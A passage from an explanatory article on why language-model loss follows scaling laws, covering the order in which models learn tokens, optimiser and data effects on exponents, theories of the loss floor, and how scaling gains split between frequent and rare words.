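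In a control experiment that strengthens the case, the researchers trained a small transformer on arithmetic problems of ten lengths, all equally common. The network still learned short problems before long ones, but changing the mixture of difficulties made the average loss fall almost in a straight line instead of following a power law.

### What comes first

In the runs on real text, Wang and colleagues found a clear tendency for models to learn frequent tokens earlier than rare ones. But the frequency of a token is only a rough guide to the frequency of the pattern behind it. The word "bank" is common, but predicting it in a passage about a particular river may require knowing a rare fact. The models also took longer to learn tokens that depend on a long stretch of preceding text than tokens they could predict from the last few words. They learned books, papers and general web text early,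 mathematics and factual material next, and code last. These averages don't separate rarity from difficulty, since a model might learn code late because it is hard or because the training data contained less of it.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) amends the quantization model so that the time to learn a unit is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and its difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. Computing x^8 is hard from scratch, but easy for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square three times. Some units can therefore be prerequisites for others, whereas the original model treats units as independent.

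Minniti and colleagues found that, among 64 equally difficult parity subtasks, the more frequent ones were mostly learned first (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80). They then built subtasks from two parities, where the answer is 0 if both parities are 1 and 1 otherwise. A network that can compute only one of the parities can determine the answer when that parity is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its average loss is half a bit. The loss on one such subtask did pause at about half a bit, then fell to near zero when the network learned the other parity. Prediction of a single token might improve at several scales in the same way, even if every unit is all-or-nothing.

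Task frequency can also change what the network learns. When simple tasks and the tasks built on them were about equally common, the network learned the simple ones first. When the complex tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently without reusing the simple ones. Two networks could therefore reach similar answers with different units, which fits poorly with a theory in which every network learns the same units in the same order.

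Text seems to help most when the model is close to learning it, so the order of learning can guide the choice of training data. Wang and colleagues estimated learning times by training a 290-million-parameter model. They then restarted training from step 2,000 with a mixture that favoured passages containing many tokens whose loss was due to drop between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture. This result comes from one small model, and estimating the learning times takes a training run, though later runs can reuse the estimates.

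The result was starker in the arithmetic task. Putting random wrong answers in 5 per cent of the training examples, all from problems that the model never learned, made almost no difference over the next 10,000 steps, so the correct answers had been no more useful to the model at that stage than noise. When a tenth of the training examples were shifted towards problems that it was about to learn, the model reached the same loss between 2.3 and 5.6 times sooner.

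### How the optimiser changes the timing

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, affects how long a network takes to learn rare units. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long it would take if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. It began to improve quickly only when the network had finished learning the more common task. They call this the Domino effect.

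Plain gradient descent changes parameters in proportion to the gradient, so a rare task, which has a weak gradient, progresses slowly throughout. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's changes so that their size depends less on the size of the gradient. An extreme version uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and makes every change the same size. Until the network has learned the common task, that task's stronger gradient determines nearly all the signs. That gradient then shrinks to almost nothing, and the rare task gets full-size changes.

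In the simplest form of this account, the Domino model, the network learns units one after another, and each takes the same time. The number of units learned is then proportional to the number of training steps, so the excess loss falls as a power of steps with the same exponent, a, as for parameters. The table compares the two predictions with measured exponents for data or training steps.

| Case | a | Quantization model, a/(a+1) | Domino model, a | Measured |
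|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 parity subtasks | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The published Chinchilla exponents are closer to the quantization model, and the refit by Besiroglu's group is closer to the Domino model. The refit deserves more weight because the original fitting program stopped too early. Neither model matches the Pythia exponents well, but small networks level off as they run out of parameters, which flattens their training curves and lowers the measured exponents. When Liu and colleagues reran the parity experiment with several settings of Adam, the best-performing settings mostly gave exponents between the two predictions.

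The Domino model is not presented as a full description of scaling. It assumes that each unit is far more frequent than the next, which is untrue of the long tail, where the millionth unit and the millionth-and-first are about equally common. The model also fails for very rare units, because a batch with no example of a unit provides no gradient for learning it. An optimiser can shorten the delay between seeing examples of a unit and learning it, but if a fixed training set has too few examples, the original argument about data still applies.

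### When learning one token harms another

Both models assume that learning one unit does not impair performance on the others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found substantial interference between tokens in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained models of 14 to 472 million parameters and examined two larger open models, OLMo 1B and 7B. In each model, the loss fell quickly at first, then its decline slowed abruptly after about 4,000 to 6,000 steps. They call this slowdown loss deceleration. On log-log axes, the curve looks like two straight lines with a bend between them.

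| Parameters | Loss at the bend | Exponent after the bend | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 78 million | 3.38 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| 1 billion (OLMo) | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| 7 billion (OLMo) | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

Larger models mostly reach a lower loss before the bend and improve faster after it. At these exponents, training for ten times as many steps would lower the smallest model's loss by 3 per cent and the largest model's by 11 per cent.

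Mircea and colleagues attribute the bend to what they call zero-sum learning, in which changes that improve predictions for some tokens worsen them for others. Before the bend, they found that about half of the change across individual tokens cancelled out. Of every 100 nats of change, roughly 75 were improvement and 25 were worsening, for a net gain of 50. Afterwards about 95 per cent cancelled out, with 52.5 nats of improvement and 47.5 of worsening, for a net gain of 5. This greater cancellation slowed progress by a factor of ten, while smaller changes on individual tokens slowed it by only a factor of 1.5.

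Some of this is probably the loss on the same tokens rising and falling, because less cancels out over longer stretches of training. The researchers also did not test whether reducing the interference makes the loss fall faster, so the cause remains a well-supported hypothesis. If it is right, part of the benefit of size is that a larger network has more directions in which it can change without undoing what it has learned. Liu and colleagues get similar behaviour from a simplified network with more skills than parameters. Its skills have to overlap, and learning the common ones can leave a rare one worse than it was at the start.

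In the quantization model, a larger network differs only in having room for more units, so its advantage should come from the rarer units far down the list. Mircea and colleagues found that most of the differences between model sizes at the bend were already there by step 32. The 37-million-parameter model's loss was 0.76 nats lower than the 14-million-parameter model's at that point, and 0.45 nats lower at step 8,192. After 32 steps neither network can have learned much about rare patterns, so this early lead must come mainly from learning common ones faster.

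## What sets the slope and the floor of the curve

The scaling law has three kinds of constant: the multipliers A and B, the exponents a and b, and the floor E. As training grows, how much an improvement helps depends on which kind of constant it changes.

Suppose the data term is 0.2 nats and has an exponent of 0.3. Halving B lowers the term to 0.1 nats, and at every scale this has the same effect as using ten times the data. Raising the exponent to 0.4 from this point on makes no difference at first, but after a ten-thousandfold increase in data, the term is 0.005 nats, compared with 0.006 if B is halved instead and 0.013 with no improvement. Lowering the floor by 0.1 nats reduces the loss by that amount at every scale.

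### Changing the optimiser

Most developers have long trained language models with AdamW, a version of Adam. Newer optimisers such as Muon treat each layer's parameters as a matrix and rebalance every update so that a few dominant directions do not take up most of it. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with AdamW and four newer optimisers. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula to each optimiser's results separately, the parameter exponent ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, the data exponent from 0.24 to 0.38 and the floor from 1.80 to 2.11.

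The fits in which the optimiser seems to change everything about the curve are unstable. Refitting with one run left out at a time gave a standard deviation of 4,612 for AdamW's multiplier A, which was estimated at 4,966. Over a limited range of model sizes, a large multiplier with a large exponent gives almost the same curve as a small multiplier with a small exponent, so these runs are not enough to distinguish the two.

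Volkova and colleagues therefore fitted all five constants to the AdamW runs alone. For each of the other optimisers, they fitted only two factors, one for how many times larger its models seemed to be and one for how many times more data they seemed to have had. The size factor stayed between 0.95 and 1.02, so the newer optimisers got no more out of each parameter, but the data factors show that they got more out of each token.

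| Optimiser | OLMo-style models | Llama-style models |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 |

The two families trained on different text, so the gap between the columns may come from the architecture, the data or both. Some of these optimisers also take longer per step, which makes their advantage smaller in running time than in tokens. SOAP's factor for the OLMo-style models was 2.57 when measured in tokens but 1.44 when measured in running time.

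In this version of the law, the optimiser changes only the multiplier. A data factor of 2 divides B by 2^b, or about 1.29 with the refitted Chinchilla exponent. The shared law fits the observed runs less closely than the separate fits do. But when the researchers fitted both to models below a billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the shared law's error was less than half that of the separate fits. This is a good reason to use the shared law for forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that the exponents are equal, because the law assumes they are and a small difference would be hard to see over a thirtyfold range of sizes.

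Separate fits can also give misleading forecasts. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted AdamW and Muon separately and got floors of 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon. At 7 billion parameters and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give Muon a higher loss than AdamW, 2.573 compared with 2.571. But this difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW).

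The advantage may still shrink with scale for other reasons. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, note that the same study directly measured Muon's speed-up over AdamW, which fell from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They also cite a study in which the speed-up stayed at about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters when the researchers scaled the optimisers' settings carefully.

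In Ramani and Jain's own experiments, which used a much simpler setting, the choice of optimiser changed the exponent itself. Their networks have a single hidden layer that keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. The inputs vary greatly in a few directions and less and less in the others. Plain gradient descent learns the high-variance directions quickly and the rest slowly, while an optimiser that evens out these speeds learns more directions in the same time. When the variances fell off roughly as they do in language, the loss fell as a power of network size, with an exponent of 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. When the variances were more even, most of the gap between the optimisers disappeared.

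These runs all lasted 2,000 steps, regardless of network size. With enough steps, gradient descent would approach nearly the same solution as the other methods, so gradient descent's low exponent partly reflects larger networks stopping further from their best loss. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the result carries over to language models. They propose training on text processed to even out the variances, which should shrink or eliminate Muon's advantage.

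*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) also reports exponents that depend strongly on the optimiser, but they describe activity inside the network, not its loss. Jha and Reagen widened the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and measured how many directions the activity in those layers really uses. Their stricter measure is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ is the variance along each direction. Four directions with equal variance score 4, but if one has 70 per cent of the variance and the other three have 10 per cent each, the score is 1.9.

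For the rarest third of token occurrences, this score grew as width to the power 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. Doubling the width therefore multiplied the number of directions in use by about 1.4 with AdamW and 2.0 with Muon. The AdamW points scatter widely around their line, but models of about twice the size showed a similar gap between the two optimisers.

To check whether AdamW was merely slower, Jha and Reagen trained networks with it for twice as many steps, until the loss was close to that reached with a restricted form of Dion, an optimiser related to Muon. Over all tokens, the exponents were then 0.03 for AdamW and 0.50 for Dion. Networks with similar losses can therefore use added width very differently, and these exponents cannot be used as a or b in the scaling law.

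### Changing the network or the text

Better network designs have mostly changed the multiplier. Hestness's group found this in four fields. Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, point to the same pattern in language, where the losses of transformers and LSTMs (an older recurrent design) differ by a constant factor over a wide range of sizes. Jha and Reagen cite an exception among models that predict the forces between atoms, where designs that build in the symmetries of physical space have steeper curves.

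Another possible exception is the parameterisation, the rule for how starting values and learning rates change with a network's width. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, measured a parameter exponent of about 0.35 with the standard rule and 0.5 with a rule that keeps the learning of internal features steady as width grows. They call this evidence preliminary. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

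Changing the data moves the exponent more reliably. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) found that switching image classification datasets or adding noise to the images strongly affected the exponent, while merging the classes into broader categories had no effect on it.

Barkeshli and colleagues similarly simplified language in stages. They trained small transformers on real web text, on text generated by two-layer and one-layer transformers, and on text from a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before.

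| Training text | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 | 5.40 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 4.04 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 3.81 |
| Educational web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 3.18 |

Simpler text has a higher floor because the earlier tokens give less information about the next one. The parameter exponent nearly halves from bigram text to real text, while the data exponent barely changes.

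An exponent also depends on how researchers fit it. Michaud's group got an exponent of 0.083 from the Pythia losses. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted those losses with a floor added to the formula, the exponent nearly doubled and the squared error fell almost tenfold. On the Chinchilla data, fitting each model size separately gave data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with about a sixth of the squared error of the standard formula. Separate fits have many more constants to adjust, so some of that improvement is automatic, but a single data exponent for all model sizes may be only an approximation.

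### Geometric theories of the exponent

Sharma and Kaplan derive the exponent from the number of independent ways the data can vary. Suppose a network learns a smooth function of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, by dividing the input space into N equal cells and fitting a simple function in each. Each cell has sides of length N^(−1/d). If the network fits a constant in each cell, its error is proportional to the length of a side, and the squared error falls as N^(−2/d). If it fits a sloping plane, the error is proportional to the square of that length, and the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). Close to its minimum, cross-entropy behaves like squared error, so the parameter exponent should be about 4/d.

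An image has thousands of pixels, but realistic images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. In the theory, they lie on a curved surface, or manifold, of dimension d. The exponent would then depend on the data rather than the architecture, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests. The theory also attributes the small exponents to the fact that halving the side of every cell takes 2^d times as many cells.

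The prediction held when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks, for which they could vary d. They could not test the prediction on language because they could not measure d well enough, and their estimate for GPT-style models is only a lower bound. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348, from a formula with a floor, implies about 11. Because the theory could fit either number, it does not yet explain much about language.

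Bahri and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, apply this argument only when developers add the scarce resource while the other is plentiful: parameters to a small network with ample data, or data to a large network. They call these cases resolution-limited. If developers instead keep adding data to a small network, its loss approaches the lowest that a network of that size can reach, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D. Similarly, widening an already large network on a fixed dataset shrinks the remaining gap as 1/width.

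Bahri and colleagues call these cases variance-limited, because the gap comes from chance differences in which examples the training set contains or in the network's random starting values. The squared error of an average over D measurements falls as 1/D for the same reason. The exponent is 1 whatever the data or the architecture. They found both kinds of scaling in standard networks. The Chinchilla formula cannot describe both, because it uses the same data exponent for every model size.

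Superposition gives another geometric explanation. A layer with m dimensions can represent more than m features, such as topics or word senses, by giving them overlapping directions, but the features then interfere with each other. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) credit Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) with showing that this interference can produce a power law in the loss even when the features don't follow one.

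In a network of width m, two random feature directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference, however common or rare the features are. If interference made up most of the excess loss, that loss would fall as 1/m. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width when depth is fixed, and as the cube when depth grows in proportion, so the parameter exponent would be between a third and a half. The Chinchilla exponent is near the bottom of that range. But if this simple account were right, changing the text should make little difference to the exponent, and in Barkeshli's experiments it changed the exponent by a factor of two.

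### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues predict the data exponent from two measurements of the text. They first work out how far back a model can usefully look. It can learn to use a token n places back only if the training data shows that tokens n places apart are correlated. The strongest such correlation falls with distance as n^−β. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about D^(−1/2), which hide any weaker real ones. The useful distance is therefore where n^−β equals D^(−1/2), so it grows as D^(1/(2β)).

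The other measurement is how much a longer context helps. The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its limit as n^−γ. If a model quickly learns to make good use of everything within the useful distance, most of its excess loss comes from what lies beyond, and

excess loss ∝ (D^(1/(2β)))^−γ = D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. With ten times the data, a model should be able to use context 3.7 times as long, and its excess loss should fall by 35 per cent. The predicted exponent for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers from scratch, and the measured slopes on both datasets agreed with the predictions within their uncertainty.

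The researchers tested the theory more closely by following the loss at each context length separately. The curves start to fall at different amounts of data, but they almost coincide when the data is rescaled by n^(2β) and the loss by n^−γ, as the theory requires. The researchers also found that models learn quickly within the useful distance, for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They do not expect this to hold for shallow networks, which would need far more data to use long contexts.

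This is the most specific of the theories, since it leaves no constant to adjust after measuring the text. But measuring γ relies on trained models, because nobody can estimate the entropy of long contexts by counting, though different architectures gave similar values. The comparison also uses the slope of the loss with no floor subtracted, so the exponents are not directly comparable with Chinchilla's. In these experiments, the useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models have contexts of 100,000 or more.

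If the exponent comes from the statistics of the text, developers might be able to change it by choosing which text to train on. Cagnetta and colleagues cite Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who selected training examples so that the error fell faster than a power law.

### A power law from data without one

Cagnetta's theory and the quantization model both derive the power law in the loss from power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law without them. They took a graph with 8,192 nodes and about 50,000 links placed at random, so that every node had roughly 12 links and none was much more common than the others. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next node in walks on this graph, where each step follows a random link from the current node. The correlation between steps of a walk fades exponentially with distance, which is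 faster than any power law.

The loss still followed a power law with a floor, and the exponents were about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve had about 7 times the squared error of the power law for parameters and 24 times for data. A graph in which the number of links per node does follow a power law gave similar curves, though the fit for parameters was slightly worse.

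The power law in the loss of language models therefore need not come from power laws in language. Word frequencies and long-range correlations may still set the exponents for language, which are lower than those for the random graph. The choice of an exponential as the alternative to the power law also matters, because many other curves fall quickly and then level off.

A random walk is simple enough to learn by counting. A program that recorded how often each node followed each other node would have an excess loss that falls as 1/D, an exponent of 1. The transformer's exponent is lower, at 0.75, even though it only has to learn the same table of probabilities. The slope must therefore depend partly on how networks learn, and not only on the data.

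### Why the floor is not the entropy of language

Volkova fitted the formula separately for different optimisers and got floors (E) 0.31 nats apart. The entropy of the text cannot depend on the optimiser, so these floors cannot all equal it, as they would if the formula were exact.

The floor also depends on the models in the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated a floor of 3.18 nats for educational web text with contexts of 50 tokens. With contexts of 100 tokens and a different fitting method, the floor for two-layer transformers was 2.80 nats. If the formula holds, ever wider two-layer transformers would approach a loss of 2.80 nats with that context, and a deeper network might do better. Barkeshli and colleagues add that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true probability distribution generates it.

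A further doubt comes from a conjecture by Wolfgang Hilberg, a German telecommunications engineer, who in 1990 reanalysed Claude Shannon's experiments on how well people predict English text. In the form given by Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Hilberg's hypothesis is that the total entropy of t tokens of text is about

H(t) = ht + ct^β

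where h and c are constants, and β, a different quantity from Cagnetta's β, is between 0 and 1. Dividing by t gives the average entropy per token, h + ct^(β−1). This approaches h as the context grows, but slowly. Hilberg estimated β at 0.5 from passages of at most 100 characters, and later work with compression programs on much larger collections, in several languages, puts it near 0.8. At 0.8, halving the distance to h takes 32 times as much context. If the average entropy in a window of 2,000 tokens is 0.2 nats above h, it is still 0.1 above in a window of 64,000, and 0.05 above in a window of about 2 million.

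Dębowski illustrates how text could behave like this with an artificial source called a Santa Fe process. Each token gives the number of a fact and its yes-or-no answer. Coin flips set each answer in advance, and it never changes, so an answer adds one bit of new information only the first time its fact is mentioned. If some facts come up far more often than others, following a power law, the number of different facts mentioned in t tokens grows as t^β. New facts keep appearing, but ever more rarely, so the text becomes slightly more predictable the longer it goes on, for a reader who remembers everything so far.

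Dębowski uses the same reasoning to derive neural scaling from word frequencies, with the amount of training text in place of the context. The resulting formulas match those of the quantization model and, with β at 0.8, predict exponents of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Both predictions are higher than the exponents Kaplan's group measured (0.095 and 0.076) and lower than the refitted Chinchilla exponents (0.37 and 0.35).

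If Hilberg's hypothesis is even roughly correct, the floor E of a law fitted to models with a fixed context includes the remaining ct^(β−1) as well as h, even if these exponents are wrong. A model with a longer context could therefore reach a loss below the fitted E, even if the law predicted the loss correctly at the shorter context. The hypothesis also does not determine h, and is compatible with a value of zero.

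## Where the gain falls between frequent and rare patterns

The exponents describe how fast the average loss falls, but not which words account for the fall. Scaling can seem to help most with common words or with rare ones, depending on whether we measure a word's gain per occurrence or its contribution to the fall in average loss.

Suppose that frequent words make up 75 per cent of the tokens in a text and rare words make up 1 per cent, and that a larger model lowers the loss by 0.2 nats on each frequent word and by 2 nats on each rare word. The improvement on frequent words lowers the average loss by 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 nats, while the improvement on rare words lowers it by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats. The frequent words contribute seven and a half times as much to the fall in average loss, even though the model improved ten times as much on each rare word.

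*Leviathan* (2026) reports gains for rare and common tokens separately, though the gains came from a new design and not from scale. An ordinary language model has few training examples for the rare tokens in its embedding table. Leviathan computes the embeddings with a shared function, so training on one token also helps others. At 1.2 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 1.65 nats on tokens that occurred fewer than ten times in a sample of the training text, and by 0.028 nats on tokens that occurred between 10,000 and 100,000 times. But the test text contained only 2,325 of these rare tokens, compared with 514,653 of the common ones. Multiplying the gains by these counts shows that the common tokens contributed nearly four times as much to the total reduction in loss.

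Common tokens also account for much of the loss that remains. On *Paloma* (2023), a collection of test text and code from 546 domains, about 5 per cent of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the 7-billion-parameter Pythia model's total loss, even though the average loss per occurrence of a common token was low.

### The 2,500 most frequent words

In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Kim (2025) investigated why models improve when their vocabulary grows. Kim trained models with 85 million non-embedding parameters on the same educational web text, using vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. The 2,500 most frequent words cover about 74 per cent of that text, and nearly all of them already had their own token in the smallest vocabulary. A larger vocabulary therefore adds mostly rare tokens. A rare word that a smaller vocabulary splits into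 common pieces gets its own token, which the model sees too seldom to learn well.

With the largest vocabulary, the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.18 to 13.40 nats, while the loss on the 2,500 most frequent fell by about 0.1. The average loss still fell, from 3.179 to 3.136, because the small improvement on frequent words outweighed the large increase on rare ones.

Kim argues that larger networks improve in much the same way. On the Paloma text, the loss on the 2,500 frequent words fell from 4.48 nats in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 3.38 in the one with 6.9 billion. Kim also gives these words' share of the total loss, so we can check how much they contributed to the improvement. We calculated the last two columns of this table from Kim's rounded figures; Kim does not report them.

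| Parameters | Average loss | Share from frequent words | Loss from frequent words | Loss from all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 4.32 | 48% | 2.07 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 70% | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 6.9 billion | 2.26 | 70% | 1.58 | 0.68 |

From the smallest model to the largest, frequent words contributed 0.49 nats to the fall in average loss, and all other tokens contributed 1.57. The other tokens therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the gain, which is the opposite of Kim's conclusion.

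This result depends heavily on the smallest model. Between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, frequent words contributed about 70 per cent of the gain. By the same calculation, they contributed about 57 per cent between 1 and 7 billion parameters in OLMo-2, a newer family of open models. The smallest Pythia model's average looks oddly high. The exponent Michaud's group measured for Pythia implies a fall of about 17 per cent between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, but Kim's figures fall by 42 per cent. The small model may do exceptionally badly on some of Paloma's more unusual text, such as code in rare programming languages.

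"All other tokens" covers more than rare words. If the figures of 4.48 and 3.38 nats are averages over occurrences, frequent words make up about 47 per cent of the test tokens, and the largest model's average loss on the remaining 53 per cent is only about 1.3 nats, much lower than on the frequent words. That is too low for the remaining tokens to be mostly rare words. They probably include a lot of punctuation, digits, code and later pieces of words already begun.

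Kim also measured rare words, using a list of 333,333 words ranked by frequency on the web. From the 1-billion to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, loss fell from 3.01 to 2.55 nats on the top 2,500 words, but only from 4.99 to 4.93 on the bottom 10,000. OLMo-2 gave similar results. These results support Kim's conclusion even when the gain is measured per word. But the bottom words on this list occur about once in 100 million words, and many are probably misspellings or obscure names.

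Kim's own training runs point the other way. The table gives the losses with the 24,000-token vocabulary.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Frequent words | Rarest 20,000 words | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 10 billion | 4.07 | 11.18 | 3.18 |
| 85 million | 30 billion | 3.85 | 10.20 | 2.99 |
| 450 million | 10 billion | 3.77 | 9.69 | 2.99 |

With the list of rare words held fixed, using about five times as many parameters lowered the loss by 0.30 nats on frequent words and 1.49 on the rarest. Using three times as much text lowered it by 0.23 and 0.98. These rare words must differ a good deal from those on the web list, since the models' loss on them is around 10 nats instead of 5. So even within one study, how the gain divides between frequent and rare words depends on which words count as rare and which models are compared.

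### The rarest fifth of ordinary text

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) used a much milder definition in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*. They took four collections of English text, including newspaper editorials and a detective novel, and divided the words into five groups of equal size by frequency. They compared 25 models from four families, with 70 million to 66 billion parameters. The gap between small and large models was widest on the rarest fifth of the words.

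Since the groups are equally large, the group with the biggest gain per occurrence contributes the most to the fall in the average. Oh's result is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that scaling helps mainly with frequent words. But the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kim's 2,500 words cover about three-quarters of ordinary text, so most of Oh's rarest fifth should lie outside that list. That fifth would contain words like "harbour", which occurs many thousands of times in the training data, and very few words that occur only once in 100 million.

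Under the quantization model, we would expect the largest gains in a middle range, between the common units that small and large networks both have and the rarest ones that both lack. This range moves towards rarer units as networks grow. That would fit both the large gains Oh found on moderately rare words and the tiny gains Kim found at the bottom of the web list.

It does not explain why models with billions of parameters still improve on the most frequent words. One likely reason is that predicting a common word can depend on a rare fact, as with "bank" in a passage about a particular river. Part of the gain that Kim attributes to frequent words could therefore come from knowledge of rare facts, but sorting tokens by frequency can't show how much.

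Oh and colleagues also followed the Pythia models through training. For the first 256 steps, the models mainly learned to predict frequent words, in keeping with the order that Wang and colleagues found. Models of different sizes did not differ strongly until about step 1,000, after some 2 billion tokens. From step 2,000 onwards, the larger models kept improving while the smaller ones slowed down, and the gap grew widest on the rarer words. In the models that Mircea's group trained, by contrast, much of the advantage of size appeared within 32 steps. Those models were mostly smaller, and an early lead on common words may depend on model sizes and training settings.

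To find out how the larger models predicted rare words better, Oh and colleagues cut the preceding text to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Predictions got worse in every model, but more so in the larger ones, which had evidently made more use of distant text. The larger models still did better with only nine tokens, so they had also learned more from the nearest words.

More training text helps with rare words too, and not only because each word appears more often. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models trained on 10 million and 100 million words. The models trained on 100 million did better on rare words even when those words had appeared equally often in both training sets. Learning the common words around a rare word seems to make its few examples more useful.

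A larger model can do better on rare words as a group but worse on some of them. *Paloma* compares the Pythia models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on each token in the vocabulary. The larger model had the lower average loss in every domain, but the smaller one did better on 8.5 per cent of tokens in one collection of web text and 32.1 per cent in a collection of tweets. Most of these tokens were rare, so noise probably explains some of the reversals, but it is unlikely to explain them all, since the smaller model also did better on the word "I" in a collection where it occurred 14,703 times. The reversals are hard to reconcile with the quantization model, in which a larger network should not get worse at anything.

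Scaling also has not removed the difference between common and rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that every pretrained model in its tests gave lower probabilities to grammatical sentences with rarer words. A perfect predictor would too, because rare words are usually less predictable even to someone who knows them well.

### Predicting rare words better than people do

Psychologists use language models to study reading. They call the loss on a single word its surprisal, and people tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal. In English, larger models often predict reading times worse than smaller ones do, even though they are better language models.

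Oh and colleagues traced this mainly to rare words. They predicted how long people spent on each word from its surprisal, length, frequency and position, and measured the errors. In all four collections, the disadvantage of larger models was greatest on the rarest fifth of the words. If a large model gives "Ulaanbaatar" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of Mongolia is", the word's surprisal is close to zero, which implies that readers will hardly slow down. Many readers don't know the capital of Mongolia and will slow down anyway. A small model that gives the word a probability of 0.01 is worse at predicting the text but better at predicting that these readers will slow down.

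The same happens during training. Up to about step 1,000, learning rare words made the Pythia models' surprisal a better predictor of reading times. After that the fit worsened, fastest for the larger models.

Results from Chinese show that this pattern isn't general. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese text and compared them with eye-tracking data from three collections. The table shows how much adding surprisal to word length and frequency improved predictions of the total time readers spent on a word, measured in log-likelihood. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

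| Text | 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedic passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fit reading times better on the novel and much worse on the encyclopedic passages. On the news reports, a mid-sized model fit total reading time best, but the fit to the first glance at a word fell from 135 with the smallest model to 78 with the largest.

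Zhu and colleagues tested the explanation that reading times follow simple statistics of short word sequences, which large models rely on less as they learn more complex patterns. This is related to the word-frequency explanation, which they did not test directly. They correlated each model's surprisal with that of a trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it. For the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.19 from its peak on both the novel and the news reports. But the fit to total reading time fell by 3 per cent on the novel and 24 per cent on the news, so moving away from simple statistics can't be the whole explanation.

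The type of text may matter, but the novel is the only story among the three collections, so we can't separate the effect of its genre from that of its other peculiarities. It also appears to be a translation of the novel that Oh's group used, and in English the larger models fit that novel worse. This weakens the claim that predicting rare words better must make larger models worse models of human readers. It doesn't cast doubt on Oh's finding that larger models do predict rare words better, because that finding comes from the text alone.

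### Frequent positions in board games

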